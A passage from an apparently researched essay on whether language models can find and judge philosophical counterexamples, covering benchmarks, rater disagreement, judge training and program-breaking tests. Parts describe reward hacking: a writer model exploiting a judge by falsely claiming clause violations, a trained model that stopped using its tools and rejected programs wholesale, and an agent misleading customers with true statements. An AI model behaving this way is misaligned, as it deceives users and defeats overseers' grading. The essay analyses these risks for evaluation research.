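Each judge gets one of the three pairs in the wrong order. Judge A swaps the two bad cases, which the expert rated only 0.1 apart, so its error is 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03. Judge B ranks the chess friends above the poker player, a much worse mistake because the expert rated them 0.7 apart, and its error is 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23. A judge that gave all three cases the same mark would have an error of about 0.27, only slightly worse than Judge B's.

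On the 2025 dataset, the best model was GPT-5, with an error of 0.080. Random ratings scored 0.173.

This measure doesn't detect leniency, which matters for counterexamples. A judge that ranked the cases correctly but rated all of them above 0.8 would have an error of 0, although anyone relying on its ratings would accept many bad cases. The measure could also miss the leniency Opus showed in Drucker and Mahowald's study. Cooper and colleagues have a second measure that compares the ratings themselves, with half of the weight on the overall rating and a fifth on the product of strength and centrality. It penalizes leniency, but a model can also reduce its error by guessing the average rating correctly.

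### What still divided the raters

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version, and other people rated far fewer. To see how much the ratings depended on the rater, the team chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

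On the second measure, where 0 means identical ratings, the raters' first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because each person's own ratings are part of the average.

Discussion may not account for all of this. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings alone, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best model judges' ratings as she worked, but felt that they helped much less than the rechecking itself. A project with little money for graders would probably do better to have each grader mark everything twice before paying for long meetings.

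Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different ideas about how much detail a critique needs. Nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less, but three large disagreements remained. Raters could agree on the strength of a critique while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true.

One of these critiques uses a case very like a counterexample. It argues against the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree, so having no money doesn't reduce a person's freedom. The case compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The position implies that the first person is free to walk and the second isn't. According to the critique, this is absurd because both have lived under the same constraint for almost their whole lives.

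Four raters gave this critique overall marks of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They all gave it full marks for centrality and nearly full marks for clarity. So they agreed on what the case was meant to show but not on whether it succeeded, and hours of discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. If Emery Cooper, who gave the lowest mark, had been the only rater, as she was for many of the critiques, the dataset would have recorded a fairly weak objection and no disagreement.

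Another lasting dispute concerned the position that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and raters disagreed about whether this would be new to the position's supporters. Their ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. A similar problem would arise if someone offered a newborn baby as a counterexample to Tooley's definition of a person, since Tooley had already accepted that newborns don't meet it.

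In the third dispute, the raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible. Three disputes out of 52 is not many, but these raters had worked on the same project and used the same rubric, and a less like-minded group would probably have disagreed more. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have given different results.

### Where models stand

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine LMCA with two other tests. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and each of the other tests for 20%.

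For LMCA, the index uses a simpler score than the ranking error. Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes the results, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. This score doesn't detect leniency either, because adding 0.1 to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

In August 2026 the highest score on the index was 73.6, by Claude Opus 5, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91. It is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain some noise, which even an ideal judge couldn't predict, so Cooper and colleagues expect such a judge to score only about 85 on LMCA. If perfect scores are possible on the other two tests, the ceiling for the index is:

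0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The top score doesn't directly measure how well Opus 5 judges arguments, since two-fifths of it comes from the other tests. The decision theory test is close to its ceiling, and one model answered 98% of its questions correctly. On LMCA, even the best models were well below the ceiling. Scores on the index had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027. Models stronger than those tested have since come out, so the best available judge is probably better than these scores indicate.

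The index measures how well models judge arguments but not yet how well they make them, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether models can find counterexamples. Cooper and colleagues describe a possible test in which one model writes a new critique of a position that already has several rated critiques. A second model reads the rubric and the rated critiques, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues say this gives fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add such a test to the index.

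### Training a judge, and training against it

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 write-up, researchers tried to make a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, better at grading other models by training it on LMCA's expert ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Training rewarded it for putting most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating, so it lost little reward for a near miss.

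Before training, the model was far too generous to bad critiques. The researchers looked at 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, none of which the model had trained on:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average mark before training | Marked 0.9 or higher before | Marked 0.9 or higher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

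The untrained judge may have given model-written critiques higher marks for their fluent, confident style. But the dataset includes some model-written critiques chosen because model judges disagreed about them or rated them highly. The model-written group may therefore contain more critiques that any judge would overrate, whatever their style. This selection was fairly weak and not aimed at Qwen, so it may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would be to rewrite the human critiques in a model's style and the model critiques in a person's, then check whether the marks depended on style or content.

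Training improved the judge's ranking of the critiques in all five of the ways the researchers split the data, so the judge hadn't simply learned to give everything lower marks, which would have left the ranking unchanged. It closed about half of the gap to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge can't have been relying only on memorized phrases. Results in Mandarin were mixed at first, with two of the five trained judges doing worse than the original model. Longer training in one of the five splits improved results in both languages.

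The researchers hope to use judges like this as *reward models*, which means training another model to write arguments the judge rates highly. They expect problems, because the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of arguing better. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*.

A judge that did well on ordinary critiques could still be easy to exploit. Suppose it gives top marks to only one worthless critique in 200. That would hardly affect its result on a normal test, but if a writer produces 200 worthless critiques and keeps the one with the highest mark, the chance that at least one gets top marks is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training works like a much longer search of this kind, since the writer learns to do more of whatever earned a high mark. The perfect result in the table doesn't rule out such a weakness, because the test used only 100 worthless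 critiques, none of them written to fool this judge.

When Opus judged counterexamples, it nearly always quoted clauses from the definition. A writer trained against it might produce cases that quote each clause and include a claim that the case violates it, whether or not it does. The best protection is probably to have people grade a sample of the writer's cases throughout training, without using those grades to train the writer. If the judge's grades keep rising while the people's don't, the writer has started to exploit the judge.

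### A scoring design for counterexamples

These experiences suggest a way to score counterexamples, though nobody has tested it. About five raters would mark each case without knowing who wrote it or how the others had marked it. LMCA's raters did not see the source of a critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it, so an editor should first put every case into the same plain style. Each rater should get the cases in a different random order, since order affects philosophers' judgments too.

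Raters would score the validity of a counterexample by answering three questions, one for each claim in it. The table gives invented counts of how many of five raters might answer yes.

| Case and definition | Is the case possible? | Does the definition give the verdict claimed? | Is that verdict wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miserable poker player, against "a game is an activity done for fun" | 5 | 5 | 5 | Valid |
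| The rural neighbors, against "close proximity" | 5 | 0 | – | Invalid |
| The person born without legs, against "only interference makes people unfree" | 5 | 5 | 3 | Contested |

Asking raters only whether the counterexample is valid would have made the third case look like a narrow win. Asking them three questions shows that they disagree only about the verdict, where experts have the weakest claim to authority. A case should count as contested only if raters still disagree after checking their own marks and reading each other's reasons, because many initial disagreements are just misreadings. Contested cases should earn partial credit, because otherwise models would learn to avoid the cases that philosophers find most interesting. They should earn more if the model said in advance which premise people would dispute.

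Importance needs a separate mark from validity, because a valid case can be trivial. The importance mark could measure how much of the definition would have to change. An invalid case has no importance, so it makes sense to multiply the marks for validity and importance, as LMCA does with strength and centrality. Unlike in LMCA, a case would not lose validity marks for being unusual.

Novelty should be judged separately and left out of that product. A model can produce a valid and important counterexample by retelling Gettier's story with different names, but this shows only recall. To judge novelty, someone would have to compare each case with the published counterexamples to the same definition and with the model's other answers. Preferably, this person wouldn't be one of the five raters, who might accept a case more readily after learning that it comes from a textbook.

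A model judge could then do some of the marking, but only after we compare it with the human raters. For a fair comparison, we could leave out one rater, measure how well her marks match the average of the other four, and compare the model's marks with that same average. Repeating this for each rater would show whether the model matches the other raters as well as a typical rater does. Opus's kappa with the majority verdict in Drucker and Mahowald's study couldn't show this. We should also report the share of cases the model accepts, since a ranking or correlation wouldn't show whether it was too lenient.

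Agreement among human raters also limits the score a model can expect. If two separate groups of raters marked the same cases and their average marks had a correlation of R, then under standard test theory even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only √R with either group. A ceiling of 0.85, like LMCA's, corresponds to an R of about 0.72. With that ceiling, a model that scored 0.80 would be close to the limit of what the test could measure, and learning more would require better human marks.

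Those marks take a lot of time to produce. A short LMCA critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so five people marking 200 counterexamples at ten minutes each would need about 167 hours in total. Discussing all 200 at the pace of the LMCA meetings would take another 29 hours, with everyone present. Discussing only the cases on which the raters still disagree after checking their own marks would take much less time.

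## Whether a good score shows philosophical skill

Suppose a model did well on such a test, with careful graders accepting most of its counterexamples. Concluding that the model is good at philosophy takes three premises:

1. The model found the cases and did not recall them.
2. Finding such cases takes a general ability.
3. That ability matters to philosophy.

### Recall and discovery

A model's training text includes a great deal of philosophy, and philosophers usually present a definition close to the case that refutes it. A model asked to attack the definition of knowledge as justified true belief can therefore score well by repeating the counterexample that usually follows it, such as Gettier's case of Smith, Jones and the ten coins.

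A model that recalls Zagzebski's recipe and applies it correctly to an unpublished definition has done what a good student does, since it had to see that the recipe fits and invent the details. But a test made up entirely of definitions of knowledge might measure little more than the ability to apply that recipe.

One remedy is to use concepts that philosophers have rarely discussed. Drucker and Mahowald partly did this, since philosophers have written far less about weeds than about lying. A tester could go further and invent a concept, but would have to teach the new word by examples, because nothing can be a counterexample to a stipulated definition. Suppose the word is "sidethank". A host sidethanks when she loudly thanks the one guest who washed up while the others sit listening. So does a manager who thanks an employee for being punctual and copies in a colleague who is always late.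 A patient who thanks a nurse in private doesn't. The model then has to find a counterexample to the definition "to sidethank is to thank someone where a person who didn't help will notice". A groom who thanks the caterers in front of his wedding guests fits this definition but isn't sidethanking, so the definition is too broad.

No published text contains that case. However, the verdict depends on the tester's unstated rule that the thanks are a reproach to somebody else, so part of the task is guessing that rule. By contrast, philosophers who disagree about knowledge have no hidden answer to look up.

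A tester could also alter a classic definition so that the famous cases stop working. Suppose knowledge is justified true belief that at least one other person shares for independent reasons. In Gettier's story, nobody but Smith believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, so the altered definition implies, as Gettier intended, that Smith doesn't know it. A model that offers this case anyway is probably reciting it. A real counterexample is a castaway watching a turtle crawl up the beach, because she knows it is there and nobody else has any belief about it. But almost anyone could think of the castaway. Definitions that no philosopher would propose tend to have obvious faults, so success on them can rule out recall without showing much skill.

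The remaining remedy is to have a person check whether the cases are new. Software that looks for shared wording would catch a case that reused Smith's coins, but it would miss the case of Ines and her library book, which has the structure of a Gettier case but none of the original objects.

Mathematics offers a clear case of a counterexample that no model could have recalled. The Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. Under the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but which sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2,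 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo it, because it would have to send one point back to two. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with proof-checking software and reports that Alpöge credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

Models therefore don't only repeat cases from their training text. But anyone can check this map by calculation, so a system can try many candidates and discard the failures before presenting one. A model looking for counterexamples to a definition of "friend" can't calculate which of its cases are good.

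### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a haiku can normally recognize one too, so a teacher needn't test both. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that this reasoning applies to models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model could pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

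They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
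| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own words didn't rhyme.

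The gap is real but may be less strange than its name suggests. Textbooks are full of definitions, so a model can recall them, but it has to work out whether a Reddit post shows a certain bias. People may also find the second task harder. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't test a human comparison group on the same tasks.

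They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which of the two it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The procedure is still worth copying, because asking a model whether it accepts its own counterexamples would take little effort. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, rejected most of the counterexamples it had produced.

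Finding an input that makes a faulty computer program fail is closer to finding a counterexample to a definition. The program corresponds to the definition, the input to the counterexample, and a correct program supplies the right answer. The 2025 benchmark REFUTE gave models incorrect programs from programming contests. Even the best systems, including o3-mini with the ability to run code, found such inputs for fewer than 9% of the programs. Contest ratings suggested that o3-mini could solve up to 48% of the same problems from scratch, so it was much better at writing a solution than at finding the fault in someone else's.

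Newer models do far better. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, let models test a program and revise their attacks, and DeepSeek V3.2 broke 65% of the faulty programs. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it broke only 24%. The clearest sign of progress comes from UOJ-Bench, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, built from programs submitted to a Chinese contest site. Its harder programs had passed all the site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, later ran other models on the same programs, and on a new set, USACO-Judge, from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. These are success rates with a single answer and no chance to run code:

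| Test | Model | Easier programs | Harder programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UOJ-Bench, June 2026 | Best of those tested | Under 60% | Under 50% |
| UOJ-Bench, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 67% |
| USACO-Judge, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 88% |

With many more attempts, models in the June study broke over 90%. One of them also found errors in more than 5% of the full-score programs for about 30 problems, where no one had known of any input that broke those programs. Finding these errors counts as discovery, but it took a huge number of attempts, and researchers can make that many only when a computer marks each one.

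Deng and colleagues also show why a test should include some correct definitions. Without tools, the model Qwen3.6-35B judged 87% of the UOJ-Bench programs faulty but broke only 17% of the easier ones and 11% of the harder ones. Every program in that test is faulty, so a model can get a perfect score for its verdicts by rejecting them all. In USACO-Judge, where a third of the programs are correct, Qwen's verdicts were right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than if it had called every program faulty. A test with only bad definitions would likewise reward a model for rejecting everything. Testers could take correct definitions from mathematics or kinship, such as those of "prime number" and "first cousin", which nobody disputes.

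Finding an input that breaks a program and finding a counterexample to a definition both require reading a rule exactly as written and searching for a case its author overlooked. A model that is good at one probably has part of the skill needed for the other. But breaking programs doesn't test whether a model can judge if a term applies to a case, such as whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child.

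### Picking out what matters in a case

Studies of moral judgment come closer to testing that part. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify what further information they would need. The first experiment used 12 situations from published collections. The researchers picked the best of several answers by ordinary people for each situation, and 590 other people judged pairs of answers without being told which were by models.

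The results are on a scale where the human answers score 0. A model with score β wins a comparison against them with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, which means raters preferred its answers to the human ones about 58% of the time. Three other models also beat the human answers on this question, and no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions.

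The second experiment used 12 situations from an unpublished collection. The researchers removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, meaning raters preferred its answers only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, while the other three models did about as well as people.

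Writing a counterexample requires choosing the relevant details, which a ready-made case already supplies. The second experiment is therefore better evidence about this skill. However, it doesn't show why the models did worse, because the new situations were both unpublished and harder to read. The models may have remembered the published situations or relied on wording that revealed the moral issue.

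Newer models seem much harder to distract. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, list the relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The models saw each case both alone and with distractions, such as irrelevant details, an emotional story about something else or an unrelated chat. Software measured how similar in meaning the lists were. Lists for the same case with and without distractions had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

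The researchers note that a model could get a stable score by giving the same vague list every time. Their figures make this unlikely, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar. More seriously, a model's lists can be stable but wrong. The 2026 study also left out half of the difficulty in the researchers' 2025 work, which had removed morally loaded words. The 2026 study instead favored cases whose wording signaled the moral issue most clearly.

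### Concepts that may have no definition

Even a general ability to find counterexamples might not matter much to philosophy if the concepts philosophers try to define have no definitions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Not all games involve competition, since patience is played alone. Not all involve winning and losing either, since a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does neither. Wittgenstein calls the similarities between games *family resemblances*, because some members of a family share a build and others a walk or an eye color, but no one feature is common to all of them.

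If Wittgenstein was right about games, every definition of "game" that gives necessary and sufficient conditions has a counterexample. Finding the first few would take little skill, and a good philosopher would soon stop repairing the definition and ask whether a correct one exists.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole, a goal she could describe without mentioning golf. The rules forbid carrying it there, which would be the most efficient way, and she accepts them because without them there would be no game. The miserable poker player is not a counterexample to this definition, which doesn't require enjoyment. Suits could say that the child with the ball is playing a game if she is trying to make ten catches in a row, and is otherwise just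 playing. That reply is easier to make in English than in Wittgenstein's German, where *Spiel* means both "game" and "play".

Suits reached his definition by asking why players accept rules that get in their way, not by adding exceptions to "an activity done for fun". A model scored on counterexamples would get no credit for asking a question like that. The dispute still supports the third premise to some extent, because both sides need counterexamples. Wittgenstein's argument consists largely of them, and Suits's definition is interesting because so many proposed counterexamples to it fail.

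Other philosophers would rather improve concepts than describe them, an aim Bishop calls revision. Carnap wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact, simple ones that were similar enough to the originals and useful for stating general laws. In one of his examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which included whales, with one that excludes them.

As Bishop says, a counterexample to a revision has to show that the new concept fails to serve its purpose. Suppose a city wants to tax owners who leave housing empty, and defines a "vacant home" as one where nobody has registered as a resident for six months. A family who live in their house but forgot to register are a serious counterexample, because they would owe the tax even though their house isn't empty. A houseboat that people would hesitate to call a home is a trivial one, unless it gives owners a way to avoid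 the tax. Drucker and Mahowald's definitions came with no purpose of this kind, so their results don't show whether models can tell serious counterexamples from trivial ones.

### Being able to do it and being disposed to

Carlsmith's distinction between the ability to do philosophy and the disposition to do it well matters especially for this skill, because a counterexample to a rule is often also a loophole. Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to deceive customers, and defines deceiving as saying something false. The agent notices that it could mislead a customer about a refund deadline using only true statements. It would need the same ability whether it then reported the gap in the definition or exploited it.

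Training can also discourage a model from using an ability it has. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving the right verdict on each program. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by rejecting programs without testing them. Its average tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56 and 58%. For the final version, the researchers gave most of the reward for a faulty program only if the model found an input that broke it. The share of faulty programs it broke rose from 41% to 63%.

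A test of disposition would have to leave out the request for a counterexample. For instance, a tester could give a model ordinary work that relies on a flawed definition and see whether the model mentions the flaw.

### Tests of philosophy as a whole

Philosophers also raise new questions, draw distinctions and build theories. The Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't yet test how well models write arguments, but the first AI Philosophy Competition does. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized it with funding from Forethought Research. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. An AI had to write most of each essay, though humans could give some guidance, and entrants had to report how they produced it. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

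An excellent winning essay would show that a person and an AI can produce excellent philosophy together. But the person may have chosen the topic and thrown away a hundred worse drafts, so the prize won't show how often a model writes something good by itself. The entrants' reports on their methods may be more informative than the ranking. A validity rate, by contrast, measures how often a model succeeds, but only at one narrow task.

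In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The essay ranks current models below PhD students in philosophy but above most undergraduates, based on impression rather than measurement. One of its main arguments is that people have some true philosophical beliefs even though evolution never selected for them. This knowledge seems to have come with general intelligence, and AI developers can aim for it directly. Bentham's Bulldog admits that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent, which would leave it wrong if it started from wrong beliefs.

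In the first of the essay's two plans, philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, developers use the grades to build better AIs, and each generation then grades the next. This depends on graders recognizing philosophy better than their own. People can often do this with counterexamples, but the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. In it, laypeople rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of other laypeople. Either the philosophers' answers were no better or the raters couldn't tell. A lenient grader would also make reward hacking likely.

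The second plan, from Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several AIs that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on philosophy. The AIs might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions about cases compared with intuitions about general principles. The plan works only if success on checkable questions carries over to philosophy, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it might not. There is good reason to worry that it won't carry over to the question of how much weight intuitions about cases deserve. Even superb performance at forecasting and breaking programs might not show how far to trust the conviction that newborns have a right to life when a theory like Tooley's denies it.
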